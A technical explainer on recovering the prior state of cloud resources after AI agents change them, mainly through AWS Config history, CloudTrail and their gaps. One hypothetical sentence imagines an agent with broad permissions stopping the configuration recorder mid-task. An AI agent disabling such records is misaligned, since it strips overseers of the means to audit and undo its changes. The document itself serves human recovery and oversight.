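# Cloud configuration history as a record for reversing AI agents' infrastructure changes

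## What audit logs leave out and configuration history records

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computing infrastructure that customers create and change over the internet. Customers manage it in units called resources, such as a virtual machine, a disk volume, a private network or an AWS security group, which is a set of firewall rules. Every resource has a configuration, which is the group of settings the provider holds for it. A virtual machine's configuration includes its size, network and disks. Engineers change these settings by hand or with scripts. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, can now change them too, and people sometimes need to reverse those changes.

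Reversing a change usually requires knowing the before-state, the configuration the resource had immediately before the change. Providers keep two records that might contain it. The audit log records API calls, the requests that programs send to the provider, including the caller, the time, the operation and usually the request's parameters. The configuration history is a separate, dated record of the resources' settings. Engineers usually consult the audit log after an incident, but for many changes it lacks the before-state.

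### How an agent changes a resource

A cloud provider's control plane APIs create, configure and delete resources, such as database servers. Its data plane APIs read and write what those resources hold, such as database rows or stored files. A control plane call can still destroy data, because deleting a disk volume deletes everything on it.

By default, AWS's audit log service, CloudTrail, logs control plane operations, which AWS calls "management events". It logs data plane operations only if the customer turns that logging on. In any AWS account, CloudTrail therefore records when an agent deletes a server, but it may not record when an agent overwrites stored files.

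With credentials and a command line, an agent can send the same requests as an engineer. The provider checks that the identity behind the credentials has permission for the operation, carries it out and logs it under that identity. If the agent uses an engineer's credentials, the log entry appears under the engineer's name. The log format in Google Cloud's *AuditLog* has a `callerAgent` field for calls that come from an agent, but the field's contents are not yet defined. Until such fields are useful, a team can best get a list of everything its agent changed by giving the agent its own identity.

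### A virtual machine made smaller

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent finds a virtual machine on EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, that seems to have spare capacity. It changes the machine's instance type, AWS's term for a fixed machine size, from `t2.large` to the smaller `t2.micro`. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance type changes* describes this fix for a machine that is too large for its work. The machine has to be stopped first, so the agent makes three calls: `StopInstances`, `ModifyInstanceAttribute` and `StartInstances`. The next morning the application runs out of memory and an engineer wants the old size back.

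The middle call changes the instance type. According to AWS, its request contains the machine's ID and the new type, and a successful response contains only a request ID and the value `true`. CloudTrail copies the contents of the request and response into its entry. A short script by the programmer hetul99 (2023), which adjusts a memory alarm after a resize, reads the new size from the field `requestParameters.instanceType.value`.

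The table shows an entry for this invented resize next to one published by AWS, the full CloudTrail record of someone deleting a disk volume.

| Field | What it holds | Resize (constructed) | Volume deletion (AWS's example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `userIdentity` | Caller | Role session `cost-agent` | Role session `jdoe`, role `Admin` |
| `eventTime` | Time the request completed | 2026-12-01, 09:05:00 UTC | 2019-02-15, 00:48:05 UTC |
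| `eventName` | Operation | `ModifyInstanceAttribute` | `DeleteVolume` |
| `requestParameters` | What the caller sent | Machine ID; new type `t2.micro` | Volume ID |
| `responseElements` | What the service returned | `true` | `true` |

The resize entry records who made the machine smaller, when, and to what size, but not its previous size, `t2.large`. The engineer cannot tell from the entry what size to restore.

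AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists every field an entry can have, and none is a general field for previous values, so an old value appears only if the particular service returns it or adds it as extra data. Even the new values can be missing, because CloudTrail normally omits the request parameters entirely when they exceed 100 KB. CloudTrail's log files also don't keep events in order, so anyone reversing a series of calls has to sort the entries by time first.

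An older entry may supply the missing value. *New Amazon EC2 Instance type*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes a detection rule that reads the instance type from the log entry for `RunInstances`, the call that launches a machine. The engineer could therefore search backwards for the launch or earlier resize that last set the size, if that entry still exists. CloudTrail's free event history goes back 90 days, so on December 1 it has no entry with the size of a machine launched in August and never resized since. Customers who want longer records have to set up their own storage for them.

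This search is reasonable for one property. Reconstructing a whole resource this way means replaying every call since the launch and accounting for the defaults that the provider filled in when the caller left something out. AWS notes that configurations also change in ways that no API call initiated, and even a perfect replay would miss those changes. A team that keeps its infrastructure as code, in files that declare the resources it wants, can look up the size there instead, provided nobody changed the live machine without changing the file.

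### Creations, updates and deletions

Reversing a change requires different things depending on whether the agent created, updated or deleted something. The resize is an update, which falls between the other two in difficulty.

To undo a creation, an engineer deletes the new resource, which requires only its ID. The audit log usually contains the ID, because the service returns it in the response and CloudTrail records that response. But deleting the resource can also destroy data added since its creation, such as orders that customers have been writing to a database an agent created last week.

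To undo an update, an engineer needs the old value of each property the call changed. For the resize, that is a single word. Other calls replace a whole document, such as the policy that lists who may use a resource, and then the engineer needs the old document or an exact record of how it differs from the new one.

Audit logs are much less useful for reversing a deletion, because the engineer needs the entire configuration and often the data as well. In AWS's volume example, the log records which volume was deleted and who deleted it, but not the volume's size, disk type or contents. The entry for terminating a virtual machine has only slightly more detail. In AWS's example, from 2016, the response gives the machine's previous state as `running` and its current state as `shutting-down`. The old value shows that the machine was on when someone deleted it, but doesn't help the engineer build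 a replacement.

A complete configuration would let the engineer create a volume of the same size and type, but it would be empty. The contents have to come from a backup. A configuration history covers only settings, and according to Google Cloud's reference, the request and response fields in its audit logs should never include user-generated data such as file contents.

### Where the audit log is enough

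Audit logs can also help reverse some changes other than creations, because some calls contain all the information needed to undo them. Stopping a machine is reversed by starting it, and both calls need only the machine's ID. A call that attaches a disk to a machine names the disk and the machine, which is also enough information to detach it.

A call that looks like an addition can overwrite an existing value. When a caller adds a tag to an EC2 resource that already has a tag with the same key, AWS replaces the old value. Removing the tag afterwards leaves the resource with no tag for that key instead of restoring the old value.

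Google Cloud's logs of access changes go further and include the difference between the old and new policies. Google Cloud stores a resource's permissions in an IAM (identity and access management) policy, which lists roles and the members who hold them. The call `SetIamPolicy` sends a complete new policy, so the request alone doesn't show what changed. But the sample entry in Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* also has a `policyDelta` field with one item, which records the action `ADD`, the role `roles/logging.privateLogViewer` and the member `user:user@example.com`. To reverse the change, an engineer removes that member from that role. Removals appear in the same field. In one detection rule, Datadog asks reviewers to check that no action in the delta is `REMOVE`.

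Google Cloud's *Class AuditData (1.8.0)* defines the delta as the one between the original policy and the newly set policy, and from that the old policy follows exactly. Take a simple policy without conditions on its roles, and treat it as a set of role-and-member pairs, P₀ before the call and P₁ after it. The items marked `ADD` are the pairs in P₁ but not in P₀; call them A. The items marked `REMOVE`, R, are the pairs in P₀ but not in P₁. Then

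P₀ = (P₁ \ A) ∪ R

where the backslash means "without". In practice the engineer would apply the same two steps to the policy as it stands today. If a colleague granted someone else access after the agent's call, writing back all of P₀ would cancel that grant, whereas removing A and restoring R leaves it alone unless it concerns the same pairs.

Beyond access policies, Google's log format has a general field, `resourceOriginalState`, for a resource's state before a change, which CloudTrail's format lacks. The field should generally contain all changed fields that don't appear elsewhere in the entry, which is very close to what reversing an update requires. If every Google service filled it in, the audit log would be a good source of before-states for updates. Google Cloud's reference doesn't list the services that do, so a team that wants to depend on the field should make a test change in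 each service it uses and check the resulting entry.

### Configuration history and three questions to ask of it

Each of the three large providers offers a record of past configuration apart from its audit log:

- AWS Config stores dated configuration items, each describing one resource at one time, and AWS suggests using them to find the "last known good configuration" of a resource that has gone wrong.
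- Cloud Asset Inventory holds metadata about a customer's resources, and Google Cloud keeps the history of their creations, updates and deletions for up to 35 days.
- Azure Resource Graph is a query service through which, according to Microsoft, customers can see which properties of their resources changed in the last 14 days, and when.

These records complement the audit log. For a disk volume of unknown origin, AWS tells customers to look up the volume in AWS Config and then search CloudTrail for whoever created it. This advice applies only to volumes created after the customer activated both services. A configuration history switched on after an agent's mistake won't contain the state from before the mistake.

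Whether a history can support a reversal comes down to three questions, which apply to any provider and any change.

Configuration history can supply the state before an agent's change only if the service recorded that state. The service must have been running, and it must cover the resource type, which is the provider's category for the resource, such as virtual machine or load balancer. It must also have recorded the resource after the last change that preceded the agent's. Suppose the history has a record of a machine from 8:00, an engineer resized the machine at 9:00, and the agent resized it again at 9:05. If the service recorded nothing in those five minutes, the latest size in the history from before the agent's change is the one the engineer replaced, and restoring it would undo the engineer's work along with the agent's.

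A configuration history can have an entry for the right moment that omits some of the resource's properties. The omission is easy to overlook because the rest of the entry looks normal, and a machine rebuilt from it may start and run with one setting wrong. A recording gap is any period, resource type or property for which the history has no usable record of the state before a change.

Write-back means turning a recorded configuration into API calls that restore it on a live resource. This is difficult because configuration histories are collected through read calls. AWS Config, for instance, uses `Describe` and `List` operations, while changing a resource requires other operations with their own parameters. Reads also return some values that no one can set, such as the creation time and ID that Google Cloud includes in a virtual machine's metadata alongside its machine type.

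The engineer can restore the shrunken virtual machine to its earlier size if AWS Config was recording and captured the machine between its last earlier change and the agent's. The size, `t2.large`, is the only property the engineer needs from the record. One `ModifyInstanceAttribute` call restores it, though the engineer has to stop the machine again. For the deleted volume, AWS Config could supply the size and disk type for a replacement, but the engineer would still need a backup to restore the data.

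## AWS Config: how it records and returns past configurations

AWS Config can give the engineer the old size of the shrunken virtual machine because it keeps dated copies of the machine's settings. The configuration recorder makes these copies. A customer starts a recorder separately in each AWS account and each Region, a geographic area where AWS runs its services. According to AWS, when recording begins, AWS Config finds the supported resources that already exist and creates a configuration item, or dated record, for each one. The history of those resources starts with that first item.

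### From an API call to a configuration item

After the agent's `ModifyInstanceAttribute` call changes the machine's size, AWS Config detects the change, calls the `Describe` or `List` operation for that resource type, and stores the result as a new configuration item. Because the item comes from this operation rather than from the agent's request, it also contains settings that no request included, such as the provider's defaults.

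Because AWS Config reads a resource after a change, the item it records for the resize contains the new size, `t2.micro`. The before-state, with `t2.large`, is in the previous item, which AWS Config recorded when something else about the machine last changed or when recording began.

One change can produce several items, because AWS Config also reads related resources. In AWS's example, someone removes an outbound rule from a security group. AWS Config calls `Describe` on the group and on every virtual machine associated with it, then records the group and the machines. The extra items can help an engineer see which machines an agent's firewall change affected, but they aren't a complete list. According to AWS's FAQ, AWS Config creates a new item for a related resource only if that resource also changed.

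Some configurations change without an API call. AWS Config scans resources periodically to catch these changes and creates configuration items for whatever is different. A scan finds only the current state, as AWS notes in its FAQ, so if a setting has changed twice since the last record, the value in between is lost.

The same can happen with ordinary API calls. When a resource changes several times in quick succession, AWS Config records only the final configuration. The agent's calls to stop, resize and restart the machine might therefore produce a single item. This does no harm, because the engineer wants the size from before all three calls. But if a colleague changed the machine moments before the agent did, the history may have no item with the colleague's setting. Such losses are more likely if the customer chooses daily recording.

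### What a configuration item contains

AWS's *ConfigurationItem* defines the fields of an item. The most useful ones for reversing a change are these:

| Field | What it holds | Use in a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| `configuration` | The resource's main settings, as JSON text | Old values, such as a machine's size |
| `supplementaryConfiguration` | Further settings, for certain resource types | Old access policies and encryption settings |
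| `relationships` | Links to other resources | Which disks or security groups to reconnect |
| `tags` | The resource's labels | Old values of changed or removed tags |
| `configurationItemStatus` | What happened to the resource, such as an update or a deletion | Telling a usable state from a deletion |
| `configurationItemCaptureTime` | When AWS Config started recording the change | Finding the last item before the agent's change |
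| `configurationStateId` | The item's place in the order of items | Sorting the items of one resource |

AWS publishes sample code for reading the history of an S3 bucket, a container for files in AWS's storage service. The code takes the bucket's name, owner, creation date and region from `configuration`. It takes the encryption rules, access control list, bucket policy and public access settings from `supplementaryConfiguration`. If an agent made a bucket public, an engineer who looked only at `configuration` could miss the settings that need restoring.

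The same applies to functions in AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. KINTO Tech Blog (2023), a Japanese company's engineering blog, published a real configuration item for one such function. The item's supplementary field contained the policy attached to the function.

If an agent tries to add a tag and overwrites an existing value, the previous configuration item can supply the old value. However, AWS's *Components of a Configuration Item* says that AWS Config doesn't capture tags for a resource type whose `Describe` response leaves them out, so an empty `tags` field doesn't prove that the resource had no tags.

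Relationships record connections such as a disk volume attached to a virtual machine, but not network traffic or data flows. After an agent deletes a database, the relationships can help an engineer find its security groups, but not the applications that were reading from it.

The status field has five values. `OK` means the configuration was updated, `ResourceDiscovered` means the resource was newly found, and `ResourceDeleted` means it was deleted. For a deleted resource, the engineer should look for the settings in the item before the deletion. `ResourceNotRecorded` and `ResourceDeletedNotRecorded` mean that the recorder doesn't record that resource type, so there is no configuration to restore.

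The capture time is slightly later than the change. In a 2014 sample notification in AWS's *Example Configuration Item Change Notifications*, a disk volume was attached to a machine at 23:46:28, and AWS Config captured the new state 40 seconds later, at 23:47:08. The engineer needs the audit log to find the exact time of a change.

### Matching an item to the agent's call

A configuration item doesn't identify who made the change. It has a field for this purpose, `relatedEvents`, which used to list the IDs of the CloudTrail entries for the change. Some of AWS's older sample items still show these IDs, but according to AWS's current reference, the field has always been empty since version 1.3 of the item format. The version 1.3 item that KINTO Tech Blog published in 2023 has an empty `relatedEvents` list.

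AWS's documentation is inconsistent here. The FAQ still lists CloudTrail event IDs as part of an item. The reference page that announces the change still includes an older statement that an empty field means no event initiated the configuration. Anyone who relied on that statement would conclude that the agent's call hadn't caused the resize. The field that holds a hash for quickly comparing two items is also empty in version 1.3.

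The engineer therefore has to match the two records. AWS recommends using CloudTrail's `LookupEvents` operation to retrieve the events for a resource. The AWS Config console can also show configuration changes and CloudTrail events on a timeline for each resource. For the resize, the engineer would find a CloudTrail entry by `cost-agent` at 09:05:00 and a configuration item from shortly afterwards with the new size. Matching may fail for older changes, because configuration items can be kept for years after the events have dropped out of CloudTrail's free event history.

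### Retrieving the before-state

The `GetResourceConfigHistory` operation returns past configurations. It requires a resource type and a resource ID, and the engineer can copy the ID from the audit log. Two optional parameters, `earlierTime` and `laterTime`, set the period to search. Without them, the search runs from the first recorded item to the present.

Suppose a colleague added a tag to the machine on November 28, three days before the agent made it smaller. The engineer could run this command:

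```
aws configservice get-resource-config-history \
  --resource-type AWS::EC2::Instance \
  --resource-id i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890 \
  --earlier-time 2026-11-27T00:00:00Z \
  --later-time 2026-12-01T12:00:00Z
```

A shortened, constructed response might look like this, with the newest item first:

```
{
  "configurationItems": [
    {
      "configurationItemCaptureTime": "2026-12-01T09:06:10Z",
      "configurationItemStatus": "OK",
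      "relatedEvents": [],
      "configuration": "{\"instanceType\":\"t2.micro\",
                         \"state\":{\"name\":\"running\"}}"
    },
    {
      "configurationItemCaptureTime": "2026-11-28T14:20:31Z",
      "configurationItemStatus": "OK",
      "relatedEvents": [],
      "configuration": "{\"instanceType\":\"t2.large\",
                         \"state\":{\"name\":\"running\"}}"
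    }
  ]
}
```

The second item shows that the machine was a `t2.large`, which CloudTrail did not. The item's `configuration` field is JSON stored as text, so a script has to decode it before it can read the size. Some fields need more decoding. For example, AWS's sample code for S3 buckets has to decode the access control list twice.

In this example AWS Config combined the stop, resize and restart into one item. If it had recorded the stop separately, a third item between these two would show the size `t2.large` and the state `stopped`. That item would be closest to the resize, but an engineer who restored all of it would leave the machine switched off. It is better to compare the items on either side of the agent's work and choose which differences to reverse.

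A script can look for the before-state by setting `laterTime` to just before the agent's first call and taking the newest item. AWS's *GetResourceConfigHistory* limits each call to a span of seven days, so a page of results can contain fewer items than the script asked for. If the machine hadn't changed for months, the first page might be empty. The script has to keep sending back the `nextToken` from each response until it gets an item, or it could wrongly report that a stable machine has no history. Pages have 10 items by default and at most 100.

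### Notifications with the old and new values

AWS Config can also use Amazon SNS, a service that sends messages to email addresses, queues and programs, to notify the customer of each change as it is recorded. The messages include a `configurationItemDiff` field, which gives a `previousValue`, an `updatedValue` and the type of change for each changed property, so the engineer may not need to compare items. In the disk volume example, the `previousValue` of `Configuration.State` is `available` and the `updatedValue` is `in-use`.

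When a resource is deleted, the previous value can be its whole configuration. AWS's *How do I understand the configurationItemDiff field in Amazon SNS ConfigurationItemChangeNotification notifications?* shows the message sent after the deletion of an IAM role, an identity with a set of permissions. The message includes the role's name, the policy that controls who may use it, and the name and identifier of the attached permission policy, but not that policy's text. In another of the article's examples, an entire permission policy is removed from a user's configuration, and the message contains the policy's full text. By comparison, a CloudTrail entry for deleting a disk volume contains little beyond the volume's ID.

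Differences between two configurations don't always correspond to actions, however. In one of AWS's examples, someone replaces a machine's security group with another. The message lists six changed properties, three of type `DELETE` and three of type `CREATE`. One deletion and one creation refer to the same network interface (the machine's connection to a network), with the same ID. Only the interface's list of security groups had changed, but AWS Config reported the whole interface as one entry removed and another added. A program that reversed these six changes literally would try to rebuild the network connection, when it only needs to restore the old security group.

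AWS says AWS Config's change notifications arrive within minutes of a change. Each message is limited to 256 KB, so for larger items AWS Config sends only a summary and puts the full notification in an S3 bucket. Before the agent starts work, a team also has to set up a destination that keeps the messages. AWS recommends a message queue for customers who want to process them with a program.

### The stream, the history files and the snapshots

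Customers can receive configuration items outside AWS Config in three forms:

- The configuration stream is the series of SNS messages just described, with one for each new item.
- Configuration history files go to an S3 bucket every six hours. Each file covers one resource type, such as disk volumes, and lists the changes from that period. If nothing changed, AWS Config sends no file.
- A configuration snapshot is a file with the configuration items of all the resources that AWS Config records in a Region. The customer can request one at any time or schedule them every 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours.

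For an urgent reversal, the engineer should start with `GetResourceConfigHistory`, because the latest history file may be almost six hours old. History files are more useful when an agent has changed hundreds of resources, because the engineer can search them together instead of requesting each resource's history separately. AWS describes how to query snapshot files with Amazon Athena, a service that runs SQL queries on files in S3.

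A team might want to take a snapshot just before an agent begins, so that it has a record to return to. This adds something only if AWS Config reads the resources again for the snapshot, rather than exporting the items it already has. AWS's *Understanding the differences between configuration history and configuration snapshot files* seems to describe a fresh reading, in which AWS Config makes a "point-in-time capture" of all resources and then generates the items.

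Most of the evidence suggests that a snapshot is an export. The same article explains that history files and snapshots contain the same items in the same format. AWS's *Delivering Configuration Snapshots to an Amazon S3 Bucket* defines a snapshot as a collection of configuration items, and AWS's guide to Athena presents snapshots as a way to export AWS Config's data. In AWS's sample snapshot, each item has its own capture time. The capture time for one disk volume matches, to the millisecond, the one in AWS's sample history file and sample notification.

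None of these documents fully answers the question, but a team can test it by requesting a snapshot and checking the item for a resource that hasn't changed in weeks. If the item's capture time is also weeks old, AWS Config exported an existing item. Until the team has run this test, it shouldn't rely on a snapshot to catch a change that the recorder missed. It can get a fresh reading of the resources the agent is about to change by calling the `Describe` operations directly and saving the responses.

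### How long the history lasts

AWS Config keeps configuration items for seven years (2,557 days) by default. Customers can shorten this to as little as 30 days, with one setting for each Region of an account. The default is much longer than the 90 days of history that CloudTrail provides for free, and even the minimum gives a team a month to notice an agent's mistake.

The retention period starts when a configuration stops being current, not when AWS Config captured it. AWS gives the example of a resource with configuration items from March 10, November 12 and December 12, 2017, viewed on May 24, 2018. With a 365-day period, all three are available. The March item is more than a year old, but it still described the resource 365 days earlier. With a 30-day period, only the December item remains, which AWS Config keeps because it describes the current state.

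This rule helps with reversals. The item with the size `t2.large` dates from November 28, but it was current until the agent resized the machine on December 1. With a 30-day retention period, the engineer could retrieve it until about December 31, even if it had dated from August.

The history files and snapshots in S3 are separate copies. The retention period doesn't apply to them, and deleting them doesn't remove the history in AWS Config. If an agent deleted the S3 bucket, the engineer could still use `GetResourceConfigHistory`.

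### When recording starts and stops

This works only if someone started the recorder before the agent's change. If the company starts it on the afternoon of December 1, the machine's first item will contain `t2.micro`, and AWS Config cannot recover the earlier size. A recorder covers only machines in its own Region. By default, it records every supported resource type there, but customers can narrow that list.

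A running recorder can still miss changes. AWS Config reads resources using an IAM role, and if the role lacks the necessary permissions, AWS Config can't record their configuration items. Some accounts also have a service-linked recorder, which belongs to another AWS service. According to AWS (2025), that service determines which resource types the recorder covers, so it may not cover the ones a team's agent will change. Before the agent starts, the team can quickly check that earlier configurations were recorded by requesting the history of a few important resources.

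Stopping a recorder creates a gap in the history, but customers can still read what AWS Config recorded earlier, according to AWS's *Stopping Amazon Config from recording with the customer managed configuration recorder*. If an agent with broad permissions stopped the recorder partway through its work, the engineer could still find each resource's last recorded configuration, but not any changes that colleagues made after recording stopped.

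Deleting the recorder doesn't delete the history either. AWS's *DeleteConfigurationRecorder* directs customers to `GetResourceConfigHistory` for the old items, which they can't see in the console until they create a new recorder. Yet the reference for `GetResourceConfigHistory` lists an error for accounts that have no customer managed recorder, the kind customers set up themselves. An engineer who gets this error can create a new recorder and try again. The new recorder won't fill in the period when the account had none, but it should make the older items available again.

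## AWS Config: daily recording, late records and unsupported resource types

Even when the recorder is running, the history can lack the state a resource was in before an agent changed it. Some customers record only once a day, AWS Config sometimes records changes late, and it doesn't support every resource type.

### Continuous and daily recording

By default, AWS Config records continuously, making a new configuration item whenever it detects a change. Customers can choose daily recording instead. According to AWS's *RecordingMode*, AWS Config then makes one item with the resource's most recent state over the last 24 hours, but only if that state differs from the previous item.

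If a resource changes several times in a day, daily recording keeps only the final result. If someone changes a setting in the morning and changes it back in the evening, there is no difference to record. According to AWS, a resource created and deleted within the same 24 hours leaves no configuration item, so an engineer couldn't use the history to find out how an agent had configured a temporary server that it deleted the same afternoon.

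Customers can choose one recording frequency for all resource types and override it for particular ones. AWS's sample settings record everything continuously except virtual machines and tables in DynamoDB, a database service, which they record daily. If the company with the shrunken virtual machine had copied these settings, it would have at most one record a day of the machine's size.

Operators choose daily recording to receive fewer notifications and to save money. AWS charges $0.003 for each configuration item recorded continuously and $0.012 for each one recorded daily. In AWS's example, continuous recording of 100 virtual machines produces 10 items per machine in one day, for a total of 1,000 items and $3.00. Daily recording produces 100 items, which cost $1.20.

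A daily item costs four times as much as a continuous one, so daily recording saves money only if it reduces the number of items by more than 75%. AWS counted the items per day under both settings and found that many resource types don't reach that reduction. The table shows three of them, with costs calculated from the prices above.

| Resource type | Items, continuous | Items, daily | Cost, continuous | Cost, daily |
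|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 1,383 | 139 | $4.15 | $1.67 |
| Network interface | 1,562 | 1,029 | $4.69 | $12.35 |
| Disk volume | 4,469 | 3,179 | $13.41 | $38.15 |

Daily recording cost less for the virtual machines, but it raised the total for the three types from about $22 to $52 a day. AWS recommends recording continuously first, counting the items, and then switching only the types that would save money to daily recording.

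In another environment that AWS measured, daily recording did reduce the overall cost. The number of configuration items for services in ECS, which runs customers' software in containers, fell from 505 a day to zero. Someone trying to reverse a change can no longer find those configurations in the history.

### A legitimate change between two daily records

Suppose AWS Config records a virtual machine once a day, at midnight. At 09:00 a colleague makes the machine larger because the application needs more memory. At 15:00 an agent makes it much smaller to save money.

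| Time | Event | Machine's size | In the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Daily record | `t2.large` | Yes |
| 09:00 | Colleague enlarges the machine | `t2.xlarge` | No |
| 15:00 | Agent shrinks the machine | `t2.micro` | No |
| 00:00, next day | Daily record | `t2.micro` | Yes |

The machine was a `t2.xlarge` before the agent changed it, but the history doesn't include that state. If the engineer restores the earlier midnight record, the machine goes back to `t2.large`, which undoes the colleague's change as well as the agent's. The mistake is easy to make because the two midnight records show only a change from `t2.large` to `t2.micro`.

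The audit log can fill this gap. CloudTrail's entry for the 09:00 call contains the size that the colleague requested. The engineer can start from the midnight record and apply, in order, every change logged between then and the agent's first call. This has the same weaknesses as reconstructing a machine from the log alone, but it covers less than a day of changes instead of every change since the machine was created.

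If the colleague had instead attached a second security group at 09:00, restoring the whole midnight record would detach it. The engineer could keep the new group by restoring only the size from that record. Restoring only the properties that the agent changed is therefore especially important with daily recording. The engineer can find those properties in the agent's requests in CloudTrail.

### How often daily recording keeps the before-state

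A small model gives a sense of how often this problem occurs. It is an illustration based on assumptions, not on measurements from AWS.

Suppose that people and other programs change a resource at random times, on average r times a day, and that the agent acts at a random time. The exact before-state is on record if nobody else has changed the resource since the last daily record. When a fraction t of the day has passed since that record, the probability of no other change is e^(−rt). Averaging over the whole day gives

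P = ∫₀¹ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−r)) / r

For comparison, suppose that continuous recording loses a state only when another change follows within five minutes. The five-minute figure is also an assumption, because AWS says only that AWS Config merges changes made "in quick succession". A day has 288 five-minute periods, so continuous recording keeps the before-state with probability e^(−r/288).

| Other changes per day (r) | Before-state on record, daily | Before-state on record, continuous |
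|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 98.3% |

Daily recording is adequate for a resource that changes about every ten days, but it loses the exact state before four out of five changes when a resource changes five times a day.

Real changes cluster in working hours, but the daily figures stay the same if the agent is busy at the same hours as everyone else. The agent's schedule matters more. If it always runs just before the daily record, the probability falls to e^(−r), or 37% with one other change a day. If it runs just after the record, the probability is close to 100%. A team with daily recording could check when its existing items were captured and schedule the agent's larger jobs to follow those times.

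The right value of r also depends on what the engineer wants to restore. An engineer restoring only a machine's size can ignore changes to its tags and security groups. If the size changes once every 100 days, r is 0.01, and the old size is on record 99.5% of the time.

In the model, whenever daily recording is cheaper than continuous recording, it has the exact before-state less than 25% of the time. Continuous recording makes about r items a day for each resource. Daily recording makes 1 − e^(−r) on average, which is the probability that the resource changed that day, ignoring changes that cancel out. The ratio of daily to continuous items is therefore (1 − e^(−r))/r, which is also the probability that the before-state is on record. Daily recording saves money only when this ratio is below one quarter.

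Daily recording also saves little money. At five changes a day, each resource costs about 45 cents a month to record continuously and about 36 cents to record daily. Companies with very large numbers of short-lived resources may still have good reason to record those daily. Continuous recording is worth the extra nine cents a month for a resource that an agent can change and that someone might need to restore.

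### Records that arrive late

With either setting, AWS Config may record a change later than expected. It usually records a change right after detecting it, or at the chosen frequency, but AWS describes this as "best effort".

Immediately after an agent's change, the newest item may still show the earlier state. The engineer can use that item, but a script that checks the history for changes by the agent could wrongly report that there were none. The audit log is a better source for a list of the agent's changes.

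A longer delay also makes it more likely that AWS Config merges a colleague's change and the agent's into one item.

Deletions can take much longer to appear in AWS Config, up to 92 hours for at least eleven resource types, according to AWS's list of supported types. Those with this delay include the access policies of Kinesis data streams, the task templates in Amazon Connect (AWS's call centre service) and the data sources that customers connect to Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models.

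If an agent deletes a data stream's access policy at 15:00 on a Monday, AWS Config may not record the deletion until 11:00 on Friday. Until then, anyone relying on the history could believe that the policy still exists. Even after the deletion is recorded, a reader who mistakes the capture time for the time of the deletion would search the wrong days in the audit log.

The earlier item still contains the policy. If the engineer finds the deletion in CloudTrail on Monday afternoon, they can retrieve the old policy without waiting for AWS Config to record the deletion.

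### Resource types that AWS Config doesn't support

AWS Config supports hundreds of resource types, including virtual machines, disk volumes, security groups, database servers and S3 buckets. AWS updates the list monthly. The unsupported types are often small parts of a service, but changes to some of them can take an application offline.

Route 53, for example, is AWS's domain name service. It keeps a domain's DNS records, which direct users to the right servers, in a container called a hosted zone. AWS's May 2026 list of resource types that AWS Config supports includes hosted zones but not the DNS records in them. If an agent pointed a company's website at the wrong address, an engineer couldn't count on AWS Config to have the right one.

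RDS, AWS's managed database service, has a similar gap. The May list includes option groups, which add features to a database, but not parameter groups, which hold settings such as memory limits. It does include parameter groups for Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, so a team can't assume that a resource type supported for one service is supported for another.

The additions announced in June (AWS, 2026) and September (AWS, 2026) closed neither gap. Before an agent works on DNS records or database parameters, the team should therefore read the current values through the service's own API and save them.

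Even when a resource type is absent from the history, its settings can be recorded in another resource's item. A bucket's item contains its bucket policy, and according to AWS's list, an IAM user's item includes the policies embedded in that user. The list has no such note for hosted zones and DNS records.

AWS Config may still record the creation and deletion of resources that the recorder doesn't cover. According to AWS, it does so only during a periodic check that runs less often than normal recording, and most of the configuration details in those records are null.

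### New types and the start of their history

AWS has been quickly adding support for missing resource types, in batches of very different sizes. In October 2025, AWS (2025) announced 3 new types. The following month it added 49, including target groups, which list the servers that a load balancer sends traffic to.

AWS added resource types faster in 2026. AWS (2026) added 21 types in January, including access policies for passwords and other secrets in AWS Secrets Manager. AWS announced 30 more in February, including the groups of machines that run containers in EKS, its Kubernetes service. AWS News Feed's *AWS Config now supports 30 new resource types* (2026) covers another 30 in March. Nine followed in June. The eight added in July included a bucket type in S3 Vectors, a storage service for AI applications. In *AWS Config adds support for 8 new resource types* (2026), the Japanese IT company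 Classmethod describes creating such a bucket and confirming that AWS Config recorded it.

The September batch was the largest of these, with 60 types. It included load balancer listener rules, which determine where a load balancer sends each request. The May list had load balancers and their listeners but not the rules, so an engineer could look up which port a load balancer had listened on but had no separate history of where it had sent requests for a particular address. The September batch also added RDS database proxies and the policies an organisation applies across its AWS accounts.

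AWS Config's history of a resource type starts no earlier than its support for that type. If a company started its recorder in 2020 and created a listener rule in 2023, the rule's first configuration item still dates from September 2026 at the earliest. If an agent changed the rule in August 2026, that first item shows the agent's version.

AWS Config starts recording new resource types automatically only if the customer records all types. Customers who record only a chosen list must add new types themselves, for example with AWS's *associate-resource-types* command. A company that drew up its list in 2024 and never revised it still has no history of listener rules.

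### Regions, tags and stacks

AWS Config supports fewer resource types in some Regions than in others. Six days after the September announcement of 60 types, AWS's *Amazon Config now supports 19 new resource types* (2026) listed 19 additions for Regions including Beijing.

Once one Region supports a resource type, customers can turn on recording for that type in every Region where AWS Config runs, including those that don't support it. The recorder's settings may therefore include a type for which AWS Config never creates an item in that Region, which is another reason to test by requesting the history of an actual resource.

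Some resources don't belong to any one Region, and AWS Config records many of them only in a home Region. For Route 53 hosted zones and for CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, the home Region is Northern Virginia. For Global Accelerator, which routes traffic across AWS's network, it is Oregon. A company that runs everything in Frankfurt and records only there has no history of its hosted zones. It needs a second recorder in Northern Virginia, and its engineers have to request the history from that Region.

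Customers can record IAM users, groups, roles and customer managed policies only in Regions where AWS Config was available before February 2022, which excludes newer ones such as Zurich and Spain. AWS suggests recording them in only one Region to avoid duplicate items. An engineer who looks in the wrong Region after an agent has changed a role may conclude that there is no history.

AWS Config can't capture tags for some resource types, which causes trouble when an agent has changed many resources at once. Companies often tag resources by project or environment, but a search for the tag `production` misses resources of these types, even if AWS Config has recorded their other settings. A list of resource IDs from the audit log avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on tags.

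CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, uses a template to create a group of resources called a stack. AWS Config records the stack and the resources in it whose types AWS Config supports. Unsupported resources appear in the supplementary configuration of the stack's configuration item, but AWS Config doesn't record changes to their settings.

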